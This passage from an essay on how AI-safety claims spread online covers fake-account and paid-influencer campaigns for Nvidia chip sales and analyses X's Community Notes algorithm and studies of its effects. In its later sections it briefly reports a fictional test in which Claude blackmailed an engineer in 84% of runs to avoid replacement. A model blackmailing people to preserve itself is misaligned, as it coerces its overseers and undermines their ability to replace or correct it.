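Coxon's critics made a similar argument from timing. *The Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his thread, and three AI policy accounts had shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo calls this an ordinary press embargo, in which a journalist gets a story early and agrees to hold it. There was some coordination, but Coxon's own statement that he asked people to share the thread is much better evidence of it than the timing. His ten requests also can't account for 173 million views.

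To show that posters were coordinating, an investigator needs evidence that people acting independently would be unlikely to leave, such as copied wording, shared tracking links, or records of instructions or payments. In November, Model Republic published two investigations with some evidence of this kind.

### Fake accounts and paid influencers

The earlier investigation, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, appeared on 10 November. It describes more than 400 accounts on X, Bluesky and Reddit that seemed to be sockpuppets, or false identities under common control. Since November 2025 they had posted thousands of times in favor of selling Nvidia's AI chips to China, and some had attacked Amodei and Dwarkesh Patel. After an unfavorable news report about Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, six of the accounts defended him in nearly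 the same words.

X listed about 80% of the accounts as American but warned that the location might be inaccurate for nearly all of those. The network also supported one side in Sudan's civil war, which would be an unusual interest for the ordinary American day traders and nurse's aides the users claimed to be. This is fairly strong evidence that somebody was running the accounts together, but it doesn't identify the client. Nvidia told The Midas Project that it had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried to identify their source without success.

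The second investigation came out six days later. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* argues that somebody had "likely" paid more than 80 influencers on X, over more than a year, to promote a series of mostly pro-industry articles. Its author, Philip Dowdell, attributes at least two dozen AI campaigns to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. The evidence is in the links, which usually worked like this:

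1. An influencer posted a shortened link to an article.
2. The link first sent the reader to an address at mycreator.studio, which carried a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. That address forwarded the reader to the article almost instantly. Many of the final web addresses contained the tag "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with links of this kind, most of them for campaigns unrelated to AI. He ties the system to Urban Legend through the tags and an older web domain that *WIRED* had linked to the firm in 2022. One influencer who told *WIRED* about a contract with Urban Legend had used links from that domain that also passed through mycreator.studio. Code from the firm's web app, archived in December 2023, contains terms for paying influencers for results such as clicks or sign-ups. An influencer who had shared over a hundred of the tracked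 links also invited her followers to become paid influencers, with a referral link to Urban Legend.

This evidence makes a good case that Urban Legend organized the campaigns, and a reasonable one that it paid the people who took part. Model Republic does not have invoices for particular posts, so it writes "likely". The evidence about clients is weaker. Only one post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The investigation links other campaigns to Innovation Council Action partly because they promoted articles by one of its advisers. Several campaigns favored Nvidia, but that does not show that Nvidia paid for them.

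Some of the promoted articles may also have been advertisements. The website Trending Politics had filed four of its five articles in these campaigns as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells editorial advertising, ran an unsigned piece praising chip sales to China, and Urban Legend created its first link to it within two and a half hours of publication. Urban Legend declined to comment. The investigation discusses three such sites, and none of them replied.

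The word "likely" soon disappeared. The headline of Radauskas (2026), *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, states the payment as fact, although the summary below it uses "allegedly". According to the same summary, 80 influencers promoted Nvidia's sales to China and posts against Anthropic. In the investigation, 80 is the total across all the campaigns, some of which had nothing to do with Nvidia.

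Neither investigation shows that anyone organized the backlash against Coxon. The influencer campaigns and the fake accounts had both been active for most of a year or more before he resigned, and they often focused mainly on chips. It would be useful to compare the influencers and fake accounts with the dozens of accounts in Johnston's September analysis, because many matches would make the case for an organized backlash considerably stronger.

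### Money on both sides

Critics of AI safety are right that donors pay for persuasion on the safety side too, including journalism, YouTube videos and election campaigns. Johnston acknowledges that many well-funded groups are trying to promote their message about AI risk to the public, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism.

The most detailed version of the critics' case is *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) by Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship. It describes a loop in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety organizations publicize alarming incidents, donors subsidize journalists who cover the risks, and the resulting fear strengthens demands to give evaluators and regulators more power. Investors in the labs also support some of the institutions that assess them. Tenbarge makes a related charge from a different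 perspective, writing of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic".

Parts of this case are strong. An evaluator that finds dangers does get more work if governments make evaluation compulsory, and readers of its reports ought to know who funds it. Other parts are guilt by association. The Foundation for Freedom Online complains that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR measures AI models correctly. It also notes that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the US government, but that alone doesn't show that the money affects METR's results.

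The same two tests can apply to everyone here. The first is whether the people doing the persuading disclosed who paid them. The second is whether there is evidence of payment or instruction beyond their agreement with a wealthy person.

The influencers did badly on disclosure, since most of their posts gave no sign of sponsorship. Three of the articles they promoted took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI, so the secrecy may not have been confined to one side. Transformer does better, with its disclosure rules. A YouTube creator who takes a grant to warn about AI and never mentions the grant in the videos would be failing to disclose in much the same way as an influencer who posts an unlabeled link. Nobody seems to have checked how many creators do this.

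Paying per click is arguably worse than giving a grant. A grant often goes to someone who already holds the view, while a fee per click gives someone with no opinion a reason to adopt one and express it as provocatively as possible. But readers can't weigh that difference if they don't know about either payment.

Tracking codes and contract terms support the claim about Urban Legend. The claims that industry coordinated the September backlash and that safety donors arranged Coxon's thread rest mainly on ties and timing. paddo calls the funding claims about safety fellowships weaker than those about timing, though he adds that nobody has answered them. None of this shows whether AI is dangerous, since neither an influencer's pay nor a researcher's decision to give up his equity determines whether their claims about chip exports or extinction are correct.

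### Wang's warning in November

Another insider's warning spread on X eleven weeks after the thread. On Sunday 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a long post titled "Superintelligence is arriving". He found it hard to imagine people staying in control of AI that improved itself without constraint. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him criticizing "lazy" thinking in the industry that treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left. He wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path".

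Wang had much more authority than Coxon and had given up much less. In a second post he defended Meta's record, including its decision to delay its Muse model for months. According to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he did not say whether Meta's own approach was part of the default path. So a skeptic could read his warning as advice to competitors.

Politicians, including Sanders, responded quickly and in familiar terms. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn lawmakers before they regulated the industry. Her question suggests that such warnings had become regular but had not yet produced the law she wanted.

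None of this coverage reports anything comparable to Hubinger's reply, in which a senior employee gave a probability and said his employer had no plan. That may be the more useful difference between the two cases. Coxon's thread prompted people inside the labs to say things publicly that few of them had said before. After that, the next warning adds less, even if just as many people see it. However, the coverage dates from the first days after Wang's post, and the post's effects may have taken longer to appear.

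The effect of Wang's post is also hard to separate from that of the news around it. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* reports that he was responding to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, who had announced two days earlier that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The proof had passed several computer checks, and independent mathematicians reportedly thought it almost certainly valid. Anyone who became more worried about AI that weekend could have been reacting to the proof without having seen Wang's post.

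## What helps a claim stay accurate as it spreads?

When people repeated Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate with the wrong deadline, it could have helped if someone else had attached a correction, or if Hubinger had worded the estimate so that the deadline was harder to leave out. Researchers have studied corrections by other people a fair amount, because X runs a large public system for them, but they have done much less work on what authors can do.

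### How a note gets onto a post

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In the early pilot, a note qualified if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a large enough group of like-minded raters could make a note qualify. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), written entirely by people who worked at Twitter, describes the method that replaced this rule.

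Their software predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is the general average, or how readily people rate notes helpful overall.
- i_u is the leniency of this rater.
- i_n is the helpfulness of this note.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement.

Nobody labels raters as left or right. The software finds the axis in the ratings themselves, by looking for the single dimension that best explains who agrees with whom. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the last term is positive and the software expects a good rating. It then chooses all the values together to make this total as small as possible:

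Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The software penalizes helpfulness five times as heavily as positions, so it attributes as much of a note's support as it can to shared viewpoint and only the rest to helpfulness. In the 2022 version, Twitter showed a note if its helpfulness was at least 0.40. It classified a note at −0.08 or below as not helpful, and notes in between needed more ratings.

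In this invented example, 100 people rate two notes. Ninety raters are at position +1 and ten are at −1, all have average leniency, and the general average is 0.3. The calculation leaves out the penalties, which would lower both helpfulness scores without changing either outcome.

| | Helpful ratings from the 90 | Helpful ratings from the 10 | Helpful overall | Helpfulness (i_n) | Position (f_n) | Shown? |
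|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 | No |
| Note B | 81 | 9 | 90% | 0.6 | 0 | Yes |

For note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which matches how they voted. Both notes have 90% support and would have passed the old rule, but only note B has support from both groups.

Besides the 0.40 threshold, the 2022 version ignored raters who matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time. That filter and another based on people's record as note writers together removed about half of all raters. X has since added other checks, including a filter that holds back notes with sharply polarized early ratings, and it continues to change the system.

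A researcher who sees a bad summary of her paper on X can't join Community Notes and correct it the same day. To join, she needs an account at least six months old and a verified phone number, and she has to build up a record of rating notes before she can write them. But she can request a note, and if enough other people do too, X alerts its most successful note writers.

### Do notes reduce sharing?

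Wojcik and colleagues randomly showed or hid notes while people used Twitter as usual. People who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. In a separate survey experiment, people who saw a note chosen by the new method were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

Those results are for individual readers. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated how notes affect a post's spread. They tracked 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023 for which somebody had proposed a note. X eventually showed a note on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these with a combination of posts whose notes never appeared, weighted to match its history of views, likes, replies and reposts up to the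 moment its note appeared. The difference afterwards was their estimate of the note's effect.

| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The comparison isn't randomized. Raters may accept notes more readily on posts that are obviously false, and readers might have lost interest in those posts anyway. The researchers tested for this by pretending that each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour. This makes it less likely that the gap was already opening before the note appeared, but it can't rule out other causes that arose at the same time as the note.

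The second column is much smaller because most sharing happens before a note appears. Notes also appeared on only 16.9% of the posts. If posts with and without notes had spread equally far, the notes would have prevented about 2% of all reposts in the collection. A note can work well on its own post while making little difference across the platform, which helps explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that the program as a whole had reduced engagement with misleading tweets.

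Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, review other measurements of the delay. One study put it at 15 hours on average, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Another put it at about 24 hours, and found that 99.3% of misleading posts had received a reply debunking them within two hours. In a third, 91% of posts with a proposed note never had one published. The figures differ partly because the studies cover different periods and posts, but together they suggest that notes often appear too late to reach most of a viral claim's audience, or don't appear at all.

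X also notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later gets a note, once the note has been up for 24 hours. In July 2026 Musk announced that they would get a direct message as well, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). Corrections reach fewer people than claims, and these messages could narrow that gap. But most viewers read a post and scroll on without interacting, so they would get no message.

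### Notes written by AI

In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed letting language models write notes while only people rate them. X opened Community Notes to AI writers later that year. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, covers their first seven months, to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of notes by people.

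Part of that gap comes from what each group was allowed to write. About 18% of the human notes argued that a post was not misleading. AI accounts can't write such notes, and X may rarely show them. But even if X had shown none of them, it would have shown only about 11% of the other human notes. The AI writers could also have picked easier posts.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test with the opposite result. X showed 13% of the notes by the researchers' AI writer and 18% of the human notes in the sample. The AI notes were submitted later and so collected fewer ratings, which put them at a disadvantage. The human notes in the sample were also shown at twice the rate of the average human note in R Street's data, so the AI was compared with stronger notes than usual. The AI still had a higher success rate than about 85% of individual human writers, but most contributors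 have never written a note that X displayed.

When raters marked AI notes as unhelpful, the most common reason was that the post didn't need a note, such as when the AI accounts fact-checked jokes. AI notes also took about as long as human ones to get a verdict, with a median of roughly six hours, so writing notes faster doesn't remove the wait for raters.

X's own researchers are more enthusiastic. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) credits AI writers with supporting 86% growth in the number of notes shown, mostly on posts for which no person had proposed one. That improves coverage if the notes are good, though X is evaluating its own product. People still rate every note, but eight bots account for half of them, according to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. According to R Street, X had not disclosed who operates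 the AI accounts or which models they use.

### Would this work for claims about AI safety?

Adding a note should work for some claims. A post that says Claude blackmails people 84% of the time needs a note like this: "This was a fictional test in which the model could only blackmail an engineer or accept being replaced. It does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use." A rater can check that against Anthropic's system card without knowing anything about language models. The same is true of notes on a chart with the word "software" missing or a joke paper cited as research.

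A note can correct the deadline on a forecast such as Hubinger's, but it can't settle whether the 10% estimate is too high. Raters also couldn't have settled what causes emergent misalignment, which experts were still debating months later.

Technical claims that look easy to judge are more worrying. The formula discounts agreement within a political camp, but not a mistake that both camps share. If Democrats and Republicans both wrongly think METR's time horizon is how long an AI can work unsupervised, a note repeating that error could score as well as note B. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a minimum level of accuracy. The filter on raters may make this worse, because it will treat an expert who keeps voting against a popular mistake as unreliable.

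The axis may also be the wrong one. The software uses one dimension for everything, but the five clusters in the map of AI accounts on X don't line up neatly from left to right, and both parties include accelerationists. If thirty accelerationists from across the political spectrum rate a note on a METR post, the formula may treat them as having diverse views, even though they agree on the only question that matters for that note. This is plausible because most ratings in the pilot came from people who had come across the post while using Twitter normally, and followers of its author were especially likely to rate. Adding a second dimension barely improved the predictions in 2022, but that result was for all ratings together, and AI disputes would have been a tiny part of them.

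As AI safety becomes more partisan, accurate notes may fail more often because one side rejects them. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumors and built an AI note writer, warns in Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that raters may keep even an accurate, neutrally worded note from being published. Organized groups can also get notes removed. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that X displayed for about a day, until a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked its followers to rate it unhelpful. Given the fake accounts and paid influencers of 2026, someone will probably try this with a note on a post about chip exports or AI regulation.

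I suspect Community Notes is useful for restoring missing test conditions and poor at almost everything else in this debate. The notes and ratings are public, so someone could check this. They could collect every note on posts about AI research, ask experts from opposing camps to rate each one's accuracy without knowing whether X showed it, and count how often X showed inaccurate ones.

### Forethought's proposal for the rest of the web

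A note on X doesn't follow a post when somebody shares a screenshot of it elsewhere. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that works on preparing for advanced AI, proposes a similar service for the whole internet. A small card would appear beside a questionable claim on any page, with brief context and a link to a longer report. AI would write both the card and the report. Other models would predict whether a broad range of readers would find the card helpful, so that it could appear before enough people had rated it. Readers' ratings would then be used to check the predictions.

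Forethought estimates that checking one tweet would take about 1,000 tokens of output and cost $0.01 to $0.10. It calls the token count a very rough guess and thinks 100 is probably too low and 10,000 too high. At ten cents, checking a post with 10,000 readers costs a thousandth of a cent per reader, and it would still be cheap if the token count were ten times higher. For a post with 20 readers, the cost is half a cent per reader, so the service would presumably concentrate on popular posts, as Community Notes contributors already do.

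Forethought sees adoption and trust as the main obstacles. Most people won't go looking for a tool that tells them they may be wrong, so a browser or social network would probably have to build it in. People would also need to trust good versions of the tool without trusting distorted ones, and companies and governments that dislike a card will say it came from a distorted version.

I think the wait for raters on X also helps keep claims accurate. It is a nuisance, but it is the only point at which a person can stop a bad note. If a model predicts the ratings instead, notes can appear without the delay, but no person checks them for the first few hours. A model that has learned what readers find helpful will also have learned the misconceptions they share. AI writers already annoy raters with unnecessary notes on X alone.

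A smaller tool in the same proposal seems more promising for research. It would work in the author's text editor and flag claims readers are likely to misread, along with hedges that change a sentence's meaning. A companion button would check whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it. Neither needs mass adoption to work, and a false alarm would waste only a few seconds of the author's time.

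### What authors can do themselves

Authors can put the main limitation in the first post. Sam Bowman added it to his post about whistleblowing only when he revised it. For the blackmail result, one sentence can include both the number and the condition: "In a fictional test that left it no other way to avoid replacement, our model blackmailed an engineer in 84% of runs." Anyone who quotes that sentence repeats both.

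The experiments on notes support this advice indirectly by showing that a few lines of context right beside a claim can change what people believe and share. A limitation in the first post also appears immediately, without the notes' 15-hour delay. But other people wrote those notes, and they were correcting misleading posts. Readers may pay less attention to a caveat from the author, or the caveat may make the post duller, so that fewer people see it. A lab that announces dozens of papers a year could test this by choosing at random whether each paper's limitation goes in the first post or the fourth, then counting the views and how many of the people who wrote about the paper mentioned the limitation.

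**Naming the test conditions in every figure** is supported only by practical experience. The argument for it is that people share charts as screenshots and crop off the caption underneath. METR's chart could be titled, for example, "Time a person needs for software tasks that AI completes half the time", which is clumsy but much harder to misread. It would be easy to test this by showing two versions of a chart to a few hundred people and asking what they think it shows.

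The recommendation to **publish a permanent explanation before the thread** also comes from practice. A forum post or paper gives critics something to quote, and it has to come first because most of the attention arrives within hours. Many people share links without reading them, so a permanent version probably helps journalists, newsletter writers and note writers stay accurate more than it helps the average reader. Writing one also takes time, and a researcher who fears that a rival will post first may not want to wait.

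The advice to **correct an error in the same channel** has somewhat better support. The 46% fall in reposts shows that a correction can work when people see it with the claim. An author's follow-up post is a weaker remedy because feed ranking may show it to different people. It is probably better to leave the original up, reply to it with the correction, and quote it in a new post, since deleting it doesn't remove screenshots. A newsletter can do better by putting the correction in its next email, as Transformer does. The research above includes no experiment on either method like the one on notes.

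How authors word a correction matters too. In the study by Slaughter and colleagues, notes in simpler language went with larger falls in engagement, though nobody assigned the wording at random. Their own paper contains a good model. A footnote to a later version explains that they fixed a software problem, that this changed the average effects over a post's life by no more than 8%, and that no result changed direction or lost significance. A reader learns what was wrong, how much it mattered and what still stands, which is more than "not possible in normal usage" told anybody. (The journal also published a *Correction for Slaughter et al* (2026), so anyone quoting the figures should check them against the final version.)

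Some authors may avoid issuing corrections because they expect to lose their audience. The closest evidence, which concerns corrections added by other people, is mildly reassuring. Mohammadi and colleagues cite one study in which receiving a Community Note made no meaningful difference to an author's follower count, and another in which users who received notes often gained followers, particularly if they had small followings. Authors who volunteer a correction would presumably fare no worse.
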